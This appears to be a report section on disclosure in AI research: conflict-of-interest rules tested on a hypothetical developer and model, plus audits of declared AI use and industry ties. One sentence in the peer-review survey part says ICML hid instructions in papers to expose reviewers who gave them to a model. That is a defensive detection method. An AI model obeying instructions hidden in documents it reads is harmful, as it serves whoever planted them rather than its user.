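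Marks and Vollberg (2026) studied how ten models rate the feelings that go with winning and losing money. In the checklist for their paper, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, they ticked "Yes" under G.1 and explained that Marks works for the bank NatWest Group, which had no role in the research. A Swiss National Science Foundation grant supports Vollberg and paid about $70 for access to the models. They added, "No funding, compute, model access or other support came from AI companies."

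This is a good answer, and the $70 is especially useful because it shows how little money was involved. But the answer doesn't mention shares or relatives. Readers might assume that neither author has any such ties to report, though "other support" doesn't obviously cover an author's own investments. A form with a separate box for each kind of tie would have made this clear.

Taken literally, G.1 is also too broad. Many people with a pension own small amounts of Google and Microsoft through a fund, and some have a cousin who works at one of them. If these authors all tick "Yes", readers could overlook the professor's fee from the company whose model she is testing, because so many other disclosed ties hardly matter. The form would work better if authors had to list ties to the developer of the tested model first and could leave out holdings in broad investment funds.

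### Six hard cases

Suppose six people each write a paper that tests Heron, and each lists her main employer on the title page. The table shows how the NeurIPS, ICML and GUIDE-LLM rules apply to their other ties. Some answers involve judgement, because the rules don't mention every case.

| Author | NeurIPS | ICML | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Brackwater employee with shares | Nothing beyond the title page | Declare, since the paper evaluates her employer's product | Declare the job and the shares |
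| Former employee who left four years ago and kept her shares | Unclear | Probably declare the shares | Declare the old job and the shares |
| University fellow on a Brackwater stipend | Declare | Declare | Declare |
| Academic with free Heron credits for the study | Declare as funding | Probably declare | Declare |
| Outside evaluator whom Brackwater pays | Declare the fee | Declare | Declare the fee |
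| Employee of a rival developer | Nothing beyond the title page | Unclear | Declare |

The rules give the same result for the fellow and the evaluator, who both receive money from Brackwater for the work. The former employee's case is less clear. She left more than 36 months ago, so her old job falls outside the period that NeurIPS asks about. Her shares are arguably a continuing financial relationship, but NeurIPS asks authors to list revenue "paid or promised to be paid", and its examples are all payments, jobs or gifts. She could therefore omit the shares in good faith, even though she may have more to gain from a flattering result than anyone else in the table. ICML's rule suits her case better because it has no time limit and covers anything that could reasonably be perceived to influence the paper.

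The title page shows where the rival's employee works, but readers may not know that her company sells a competitor to Heron. ICML's example covers only work on a funder's own product, although the rule's general wording could include work on a competitor's. ICLR handles this better for its blog posts, which often discuss other people's papers. Blog authors must declare any conflicts, "positive or negative", with the paper they discuss and its authors. Adding "positive or negative" to the main conference rules would make clear that the rival's employee must declare her conflict.

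NeurIPS requires the academic to name the donor of her free credits but not to give the amount. She might have received $200 of credits from a scheme open to any university, or $200,000 after a private conversation with Brackwater. Readers who can't tell which may distrust a trivial gift or overlook a large one. She can avoid this by stating the amount and how she got the credits.

### Paid outside evaluators

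Readers would learn under any of the three rules in the table that Brackwater paid the outside evaluator. None of the rules specifically requires disclosure of what the contract allowed Brackwater to do, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's disputes with evaluators in autumn 2026 were mainly about control over what the evaluators published.

ICMJE's rules for sponsored studies are a better guide. An evaluator who followed them would report what the developer did in the design, analysis and writing, whether it could restrict publication, what she had access to, and whether she still has that access. A journal could ask to see the contract in confidence, so that an editor could check her account without exposing trade secrets. If the developer has a financial interest in the result, the editor may also ask her to sign a statement that she had full access to the study's data and takes responsibility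 for the analysis.

Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI meets only part of this standard. It lets Apollo explain the effect of any cuts, but it also lets OpenAI ask for cuts to the evidence, which is the sort of interference ICMJE tells authors to avoid. The disclosures in METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting the standard.

An outside evaluator of Heron could cover the important points in one paragraph:

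> Brackwater paid us $80,000 for this evaluation and gave us three weeks of access to Heron, which has now ended. We chose the tests and kept all the answers. Brackwater could not change our conclusions but could remove confidential information, and it removed one table about Heron's training. Without that table, readers cannot check our claim that the training data rewarded evasive answers. Brackwater has not promised us further work, but we would like to evaluate its next model.

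NeurIPS wouldn't require the last sentence, because it asks only about money already paid or promised. But a firm hoping for another contract has much the same reason to go easy on Brackwater as one that has already signed it.

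## How often authors declare AI use: audits and surveys

Most rules on AI use rely on authors to report their own use, and several research teams have checked whether they do. Some teams counted the papers with AI-use statements and compared the count with an estimate of how many papers AI had helped to write. Others ran anonymous surveys of researchers. The share of papers with a statement ranges from about 0.1% in a broad sample of journals to 64% at one machine-learning conference.

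### Journals with and without a policy

The largest audit, He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (2025), covers 5,114 leading journals in all fields and the 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' AI use. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, almost 800 more required disclosure.

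Estimated AI use grew at a similar pace in journals with and without an AI policy, with no statistically significant difference. The paper's title presents this as a failure, which is a little unfair. Nearly 97% of the journals that require disclosure allow AI for writing and editing, so they weren't trying to reduce its use.

Few authors declare AI use in their papers. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 whose authors declared AI help with writing, about one in a thousand. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because this count covers methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for the statement in a separate section before the references. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), an audit of 1.8 million engineering articles, counted statements anywhere outside the reference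 list and found them in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025.

He and Bu suggest that policies may be moving some researchers towards declaring their AI use, since the share who did so rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. Mirończuk cautions that the analysis doesn't show that policies caused the rise. He and Bu's figures also give reason to doubt it, because two thirds of the papers with a declaration appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If the sampled papers were spread evenly across journals, authors declared AI use about as often in journals without a policy. Many policies were also new, as He and Bu point out, and papers take months to reach print.

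### Estimating AI use from word counts

Chatbots use some words much more often than people do, so a change in how often those words appear can show roughly how much text comes from AI. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human-written abstracts and 12% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 4% of this year's abstracts, AI must have written a fifth of them, because 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. In general, the AI share is (*o* − *h*)/(*m* − *h*), where *o*, *h* and *m* are the word's frequencies in the observed abstracts, human writing and machine writing, respectively. He and Bu did this for all the adjectives in the abstracts at once, choosing the AI share that made the observed frequencies most likely.

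They checked the result with three other methods. Two of these also count words, so their close agreement is not very surprising. The third, the online AI-text detector ZeroGPT, agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.66 on a sample of 30 abstracts per month.

Gray instead compared word frequencies with past trends. The share of papers containing "additionally" grew by no more than 9% in any year up to 2022, then by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray also found that about 731,000 more papers in 2024 contained at least two of eight such words than the earlier trend would predict, an excess equal to 12% of all papers. The frequency of "red", "blue" and "yellow" hardly changed, which suggests that the increases weren't simply due to the database indexing more text.

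These methods show very little about any one paper. In the example above, AI-written abstracts account for 2.4 of the 4 percentage points and human-written ones for the other 1.6, so an editor who accused every author who wrote "crucial" would be wrong 40% of the time. Looking at more words would make the accusations more accurate, but it wouldn't show whether a model wrote a paragraph or only polished it. If a model ran the experiments and a person wrote them up, the words wouldn't show the model's role.

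Gray notes that authors began to avoid some telltale AI words after studies publicised them in spring 2024. Some authors may have been hiding their use of AI, while others may just have learned that the words were bad style.

### Forty likely users for each declaration

He and Bu's best-known figure is that, in the first quarter of 2025, papers probably written with AI help outnumbered papers with a declaration of AI use by roughly 40 to 1. They divided the estimated share of AI-assisted papers by the share with a declaration. The declared share was 0.43%, so the estimated share must have been about 17%.

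The ratio is very rough. The 17% describes a large pool of text, so AI could have written 17% of the papers outright or smaller parts of many more, which would mean more than 40 users for each declaration. But missed declarations make the ratio too high. If 17% were also right for engineering in 2025, the 3.7% of articles with a statement would imply fewer than five users for each declaration. Gray's figures suggest a much higher ratio. A search of Web of Science, a large database, found 1,551 articles from 2024 with a declaration, out of about 2.6 million. If AI helped with 10% of those 2.6 million, there were nearly 170 users for each declaration.

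Not all authors who left their AI use undeclared broke a rule. Many journals exempt copyediting, and word counts can't distinguish copyediting from the uses that authors must declare. It is safe to conclude that most authors who use AI don't say so in the paper, but the evidence doesn't show that 39 out of 40 are hiding something.

### Journals that ask every author

Some medical journals put a compulsory question about AI on the submission form, so authors can't easily overlook the rule. The BMJ Group introduced one in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to the group's journals declared AI use over about the next seven months. Of the 1,431 declarations, 87% mentioned improving the writing, and only 15 declarations mentioned writing code. In surveys from around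 the same time, 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research.

The figure was lower still at 13 JAMA Network journals, which also ask every author about AI use. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, with the rate rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

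At *JAMA Network Open*, one of these journals, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 15 of 7,251 articles published there between January 2022 and March 2025, or 0.2%, mentioned AI help with the writing in their acknowledgements. The comparison isn't exact, since some of the articles predate ChatGPT and the search covered only writing and a list of named models. Still, the twentyfold gap suggests that authors tell editors about a good deal of AI use that the published papers don't mention.

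Wolfrath and colleagues also ran the articles through a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged 195, of which six (3.1%) disclosed AI use. It did not flag the other nine articles that disclosed AI use. Either the detector misses a lot of AI text or those nine teams used very little, and 15 articles with disclosures are too few to tell which.

The gap between AI use and disclosure seems smaller at journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found AI-generated text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024. False alarms explain little of this, because the same detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use,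 although the publisher required it. If that means a quarter of the flagged papers, there were about four likely users for each declaration, not 40, and just under 6% of all submissions included a declaration, almost the same share as at the BMJ Group.

He and Bu attribute the lack of disclosure to authors' uncertainty about the rules and fear of harsher reviews, and call it a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who wants authors to declare all AI use, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, "I would describe it as a lie." That seems right for an author who answers "no" to a direct question after a model drafted her introduction, but it is too harsh for one whose journal never asked or exempts light editing without defining it.

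### What computer scientists want declared, and what they declare

Declarations are far more common in computer science, the field closest to most AI safety research. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) studied disclosure rules, researchers' wishes and actual practice. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, and 29 of those policies closely followed that of one of four professional societies. None of the four societies specified which details authors should include.

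Mohapatra and Pruthi then asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The average rating was 2.95. Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, and proposing hypotheses scored 3.54. Tasks such as formatting references and suggesting titles scored lowest.

Ratings also depended on how much the human did. They rose by about half a point when respondents imagined an AI doing most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when they imagined a person doing most of it and checking the output closely. This supports requiring authors to report the degree of human control as well as the task. Respondents rated translation 3.31 and drafting just under 3, which may help explain why ICLR's 2027 rules make authors declare translation but not drafting.

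To see what authors actually disclose, Mohapatra and Pruthi had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract and classify statements from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025. It found statements in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. On samples of 100, it matched people perfectly in finding statements and fairly well in classifying the tasks. Authors mostly declared the uses that the respondents cared about least:

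| Task | How necessary to disclose (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing the paper for readability | Just under 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

This doesn't prove that authors hide the more important uses. Many more people polish their prose with AI than generate data with it, as Mohapatra and Pruthi acknowledge, so the table might look similar even if every author were honest. To detect hiding, someone would need to know how many of the papers used model-generated data without disclosing it.

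The mismatch in details is more informative, because any author could have included them. Although 71% of respondents expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. Almost half the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, which was the detail respondents wanted least. Fewer than half of respondents wanted the name of the model. Leaving it out is reasonable if the model only corrected punctuation, but would be a serious omission in a paper where one model grades another.

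The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional networks. People who answer a survey about disclosure probably care more about it than most, so researchers in the wider field may expect less of it.

#### One statement in 95 papers

Mohapatra and Pruthi also found an identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions. Its three paragraphs say that a model refined the language, that it played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that the authors take full responsibility. The papers had no authors in common. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers, classified the statement as AI-generated. The most likely explanation seems to be a template that spread from author to author.

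The statement may well be true of most of the 95 papers, since polishing is the most common use, and nobody objects when authors copy standard wording for "no competing interests". But a statement copied whole gives readers little reason to think its authors considered what the model did in their own study. It also includes everything the survey respondents wanted, so a conference that checked statements only for completeness would find nothing missing.

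### The newest statements

For 2027, ICLR made the AI-use section mandatory. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read 160 of the new statements to prepare an experiment, and sorted them by the most that AI did in each paper:

| Most extensive use | Papers | Example from a real statement |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including translation and literature search | 61 | "light language editing, readability polishing" |
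| Code | 37 | "debugging code" |
| Research help, which the authors then acted on | 37 | "feedback on conceptual framing, experimental design" |
| Agent, doing research work largely on its own | 24 | "setting up experiments, inspecting results" |
| AI only as part of the paper's method | 1 | |

None of the 160 statements reported that the authors had used no AI. Given a random sample of this size, the true share of such statements is probably below 2%. However, Leysen and colleagues sampled only papers with an AI-use section, so they would have missed authors who used no AI and wrongly omitted the section.

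About 61% of the authors reported using AI for more than help with writing, and 15% described using an AI agent. A year earlier, only 16% of ICLR statements had mentioned code. AI use has surely grown, but the new rules also list tasks individually, which may have prompted authors to report uses they would once have left out.

The real figures for research help and agents may be higher, because many statements were vague and Leysen and colleagues assigned each one the lowest level of AI use it could mean. "Assist with writing this paper" might mean a grammar check or a first draft. Several authors wrote that AI "helped" run experiments, which could mean it ran nearly all of them. ICLR has apparently got authors to mention AI, and could now ask them to say how much of each task it did.

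### What researchers admit in surveys

Surveys can reach people who use AI and never declare it. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers by Springer Nature and TBI Communications. A third said they had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% said they always did (47% among senior academics). Only 69% of respondents used AI frequently or occasionally, so some of those who never disclosed may have had little to disclose.

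*Nature*'s poll of 5,000 researchers the same year avoids some of that problem by looking at people who had used AI. Gray reports that they left about half of their use undisclosed, and that doctoral students and other early-career researchers left more than three quarters undisclosed. This pattern matters for safety papers if it holds in machine learning, where junior researchers write much of the code and text.

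#### Reviewers who broke a ban

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) anonymously surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers about whether they had followed the conference's rules on language models. The survey concerned reviewing, but 72% of respondents had also submitted papers. ICML had banned some reviewers from using the models and let others use them only for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper or polishing a review. Of the 732 respondents who said they were under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model. Of the 425 under the looser rule, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use, such as having a model identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

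Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Uncertainty is a plausible excuse under the looser rule, which didn't mention common uses such as checking technical correctness, but it is hard to accept under a total ban.

The 22.5% is probably too low. Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers replied, and Kim and colleagues excluded people whom the conference had already caught. Reviewers who had won awards for good reviewing were overrepresented, but correcting for this barely changed the result. Other measures of the same behaviour produced very different results. ICML hid instructions in the papers to expose reviewers who gave the papers to a model, and this caught about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. Pangram classified only 52% of a sample of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. Permitted grammar checkers might account for some of the rest, but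 probably not most of it.

#### Why self-reports mislead

People tend to give survey answers that make them look good. *Underreporting of AI use* tested this by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. The two answers differed significantly, which the study treats as a sign that students understate their own use. Asking about peers is a useful way to detect underreporting, but students may also overestimate their peers' use.

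The same wish to look good should also make people overstate how often they disclose AI use. In the Springer Nature survey, 70% of medical researchers said they always disclosed it. If half of the BMJ Group's submissions had involved AI and 70% of those authors had declared it, 35% of submissions would have included a declaration, about six times as many as did. The survey respondents and BMJ authors answered in different years and may differ in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain unless some respondents overstated how often they disclose.

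Surveys also count people, while audits count papers. A researcher who used a chatbot on one of her last ten papers is an AI user in a survey, but nine of her papers have nothing to declare. So surveys would show more AI use than audits even if every researcher were honest.

### Why the rates differ so widely

| Audit | Papers | How authors declare | Share with a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Leading journals, published since 2023 | Varies by journal | 0.1% |
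| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open*, published 2022 to 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 13 JAMA Network journals, submitted 2023 to 2025 | Compulsory question | 2.7% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | Engineering journals, published 2025 | Varies by publisher | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 49 BMJ Group journals, submitted 2024 | Compulsory question | 5.7% |
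| Mohapatra and Pruthi | EMNLP 2025, accepted | Main text or checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR 2026, submitted | Separate section | 64% |

Authors declare AI use more often when asked directly. In the engineering audit, most statements came from one publisher, Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. The gap between submitted and published papers at *JAMA Network Open* also suggests that many authors will disclose AI use when asked but won't volunteer it in print.

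ICLR and the BMJ Group both asked authors about AI use, so being asked can't explain why ICLR's figure is 11 times the BMJ Group's. ICLR's papers came about a year later, when more people used AI, and computer scientists adopted it early. Gray collected estimates for 2024 that up to 22% of computer science preprints and 7% to 9% of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals used AI. That difference is only about threefold, so computer scientists are probably also more willing to admit using AI. They may worry less about the stigma, and ICLR had warned that it could reject papers for hiding AI use.

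The ICLR figure also suggests that word counts miss a lot of AI use. If 64% of authors declare using AI, actual use must be at least that high, well above any estimate in Gray's table. Light polishing may leave too few traces for word counts to detect. Nobody knows how many of the other 36% used AI without saying so, but the 2027 sample, in which no one claimed not to have used AI, suggests that many did.

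### Safety papers

Nobody appears to have audited AI-use statements in safety papers separately. Mohapatra and Pruthi give no breakdown by topic, and neither do Leysen and colleagues, whose 150 experimental papers came from 19 of ICLR's subject areas. The ICLR figures are the best available guide to safety papers at machine-learning conferences. They don't apply to forum posts or system cards, which none of these audits covered.

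Such an audit would be fairly easy, because ICLR's submissions and their subject areas are public. It would need a category that the existing studies lack, for AI grading of model answers. Leysen and colleagues would presumably file the Brackwater paper under research help, since Heron proposed the hypothesis, and Mohapatra and Pruthi's 21 tasks don't include grading another model's answers. An auditor of safety papers would have to record which model did the grading and whether it was the model under test.

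## How common industry ties are and how often they go unstated

Company ties are easier to count than AI use because authors who work for a company usually list it as their affiliation. Researchers have counted these affiliations in tens of thousands of machine-learning papers. Ties that authors leave out are much harder to find, and the closest evidence on them comes from research on social media rather than AI safety.

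### Company authors in language research

Bosten and Kleinberg collected nearly every paper that ACL's conferences and journals published from 2000 to 2024, then dropped those with missing or garbled data. Of the remaining 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter between 2002 and 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024.

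Text matching was used to sort the affiliations into industry and non-industry. Terms such as "GmbH" or "Corporation" and names such as Meta, OpenAI and Uber marked an affiliation as industry, while universities, research institutes and nonprofits counted as non-industry. The patterns covered 99.62% of affiliations. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a company with an unfamiliar name could still be put in the wrong group.

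About nine in ten of the industry papers also had an author without a company affiliation. The 27.65% therefore includes both papers written almost entirely inside a company and papers where one student listed the company where she interned.

The count also misses every tie that isn't in the byline, including grants, shares and former jobs. It would class the Brackwater study as an industry paper, but if the professor had written it alone, with the same free use of Heron and the same consulting fee, the study would have counted as academic.

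### Safety papers from five companies

Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. These eleven institutions produced 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 383 (33%) came from the companies. This isn't the companies' share of the whole field, because the sample includes other universities, nonprofits and government bodies only where they co-wrote papers with one of the eleven.

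Safety work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind was cited much more than that from any of the six universities, and this was true of each company individually. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The true gap is probably larger, since the data seem to lack an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people use a model. They divided each paper among institutions according to its authors, so Brackwater would get two thirds of the Heron paper:

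| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addictive features | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

Companies study misinformation and medical uses much less than you would expect from their overall research output, and hallucinations more than you would expect. A plausible reason is that hallucinations annoy customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. Research on bias and ethics also comes mainly from universities.

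Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed models. That is a bit one-sided, because university papers rarely covered these topics either (6%, compared with 4% of company papers). The sample also excludes system cards, where developers discuss risks such as persuasion.

### Company money in the acknowledgements

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and found that about 10% named a company as a funder. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower bounds because the funding data come mainly from acknowledgements, and authors sometimes forget to thank a funder or choose not to.

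The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. But Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of only 0.133 between funding type and citations. They interpret this as funding accounting for 13.3% of the variation, but squaring the correlation, the usual calculation, gives less than 2%. Companies may also fund people who were already prominent, or widely cited tools such as Meta's programming library PyTorch.

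In language research, Gnewuch and Ruas found that 11% of papers at the ACL and EMNLP conferences acknowledged company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg, who covered a longer period, found company authors on about a third of papers at the same two conferences. Company employees don't usually acknowledge their salary as funding, so counting funding acknowledgments misses many of them, and counting affiliations misses company grants.

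Some publications now mark company work for their readers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. Readers can spot such sources without looking anyone up. Of the four methods, only the count of funders would still link the Brackwater study to the company if the professor had written it alone:

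| Who counted | The Brackwater paper | The same study by the professor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Industry | Academic |
| Strauss and colleagues | Two thirds company, one third university | University |
| Bengio and colleagues | Asterisk | No asterisk |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Probably company-funded, because of the free access | Probably company-funded |

None of the four methods would pick up her consulting fee.

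### Undeclared ties in social media research

In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) looked for ties that authors had left out. They checked all 1,210 authors on 295 social media articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. Cailin O'Connor, one of the study's four authors, also co-wrote the open letter to philosophy journals.

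An author had a tie if one of these companies had employed or funded them, or if they had published with its staff. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found such ties in OpenAlex, which covers authors' other papers, and in the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They confirmed every job and grant by hand from a separate source. A tie counted as disclosable only if it fell within the journal's period for competing interests, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

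Readers could identify a company tie in 20% of the articles from the affiliations, acknowledgements or competing-interests statement. The search found disclosable ties for 49%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, about 95 (42%) had a disclosable tie.

The most common tie was an earlier paper with a company's employee, which many researchers wouldn't consider an interest, so it would be wrong to conclude that 42% of these teams were dishonest. An article counted as tied if even one author had a tie, and only 21% of authors did. A Microsoft grant counted as a tie even for an article about Twitter, though there is a case for that, since findings about one platform can affect its competitors.

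In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman and others describe researchers who disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests in the same article. They guess that researchers see their ties as irrelevant to their work. That seems right, because someone trying to hide a grant would be unlikely to acknowledge it in the article.

The search also missed many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked it against the CVs of academics who had edited the articles, and found that public sources revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. We can't correct for this by multiplying the 42% by seven, since many of the missing years belong to people with other known ties. The search would also have missed shares, consulting and unpublished collaborations. The 42% therefore leaves out some financial ties, but it is still too high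 for readers who doubt that co-authorship is a competing interest.

The team kept the data private to avoid exposing the people in it, so outsiders can't recheck individual cases. But the team's own competing-interests statement is unusually thorough and even mentions accommodation that Google and Meta paid for at two meetings.

About a third of the 80 academic editors also had a disclosable tie, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published. None of these ties appeared in the articles. An audit of safety papers that looked only at authors would miss ties like these.

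### What an audit of safety papers would need

Safety researchers depend on AI developers for access much as social media researchers depend on platforms, so similar omissions wouldn't be surprising. But the rate could be quite different, because many safety papers openly list company affiliations and conferences ask about different ties than *Science* and *Nature* do.

An auditor would first need a list of papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) offers a starting point, with a collection that includes work from 35 labs, among them Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. But a list built from well-known labs could miss a lone professor with a company grant, the kind of author an audit is meant to find. A better list would also include a random sample of safety papers from the main conferences.

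The auditor should read the final versions of papers, where authors have to declare their interests, and apply each conference's own rule and time limit. An undeclared tie that breaks a rule is a different finding from one that no rule covers. OpenReview profiles would help the auditor find past jobs, and acknowledgements in earlier papers would help find past grants.

Software could do much of the reading needed to find industry ties. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* describes InfluenceMapper, which extracts the organisations that authors disclose and sorts their relationships into up to 40 types. Its developers ran it on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer, and a person then decided which organisations counted as industry. The tool can find only disclosed ties, but a grant missing from one paper's disclosures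 may well appear in another paper by the same author.

A public search would still miss many shares and free model credits, because they often leave no public record. To estimate how much the search missed, the auditor could ask a random sample of authors, in confidence, for a complete list of their ties and compare it with what the search found. Recording whether each tie was to the developer of the model under test would also help, because a professor who tests Brackwater's model Heron on a Brackwater grant has a more direct interest than one who once wrote a paper with someone at Google.

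### The sponsorship effect in medicine and nutrition

Counts of ties don't show whether the ties change what researchers find. The best evidence on that is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies had favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

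*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that favourable conclusions were 1.34 times as common in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies (interval 1.19 to 1.51). For results about harm, the nearest match to safety research, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies could therefore have been considerably less likely than others to give favourable results on harm, or almost three times as likely.

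Readers couldn't have spotted the problem by checking for the usual signs of poor method, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding. But their conclusions matched their results less often, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers list other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question.

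Personal ties may matter too. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a study of randomised trials in which lead investigators with financial ties to a company were more likely to report positive outcomes. The professor's consulting fee is one such tie.

The evidence is less clear for nutrition research. Bosten and Kleinberg also cite an analysis in which studies with full industry funding were seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. But *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, says that bias isn't necessarily greater in studies with food-industry sponsors, except in research on artificially sweetened drinks and weight.

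Later studies of narrow medical fields have often found no significant effect. In *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, the main outcome was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The difference wasn't significant, but the ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly Cochrane's figure, so the review may have had too few trials. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* also covered a small set of trials, and found no link between the risk of sponsorship bias and how well software treated insomnia.

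The closest test involving AI concerns products that look for broken bones in X-rays. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compared four industry-funded studies with 11 others. The products caught more fractures in the funded studies (94%, compared with 89% in the rest) but also raised more false alarms (14% of patients without a fracture, compared with 10%). The confidence intervals overlap, and the results look more like a trade-off between missed fractures and false alarms than a clear advantage for the sponsors.

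It's reasonable to expect some sponsorship effect in safety research, but not to assume the 1.27 figure applies there, because AI developers don't always benefit from reassuring results.

### Biased results, choice of topic and selective publication

A pile of reassuring papers from Brackwater could have several causes, and a count of papers can't tell them apart:

| Cause | What happens at Brackwater | How outsiders could detect it |
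|---|---|---|
| Biased results | A team drops the requests on which Heron does worst | Repeat the test with all the requests |
| Choice of topic | Managers pay for work on hallucinations but not on persuasion | Compare topics with those of independent researchers |
| Selective publication | Managers hold back accurate but alarming papers | Compare a list of all studies begun with those published |

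The figures from Strauss and colleagues and part of the social media audit are evidence about research topics. In the audit, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. They suspect that companies shift attention away from their products and toward their users, but acknowledge that companies may just support researchers who already had those interests.

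Joint work may not have the same problem. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found minimal differences in content between joint papers and purely academic ones at two leading AI conferences, possibly because university researchers were usually listed first on the joint papers. Strauss and colleagues' count also includes papers that companies wrote alone.

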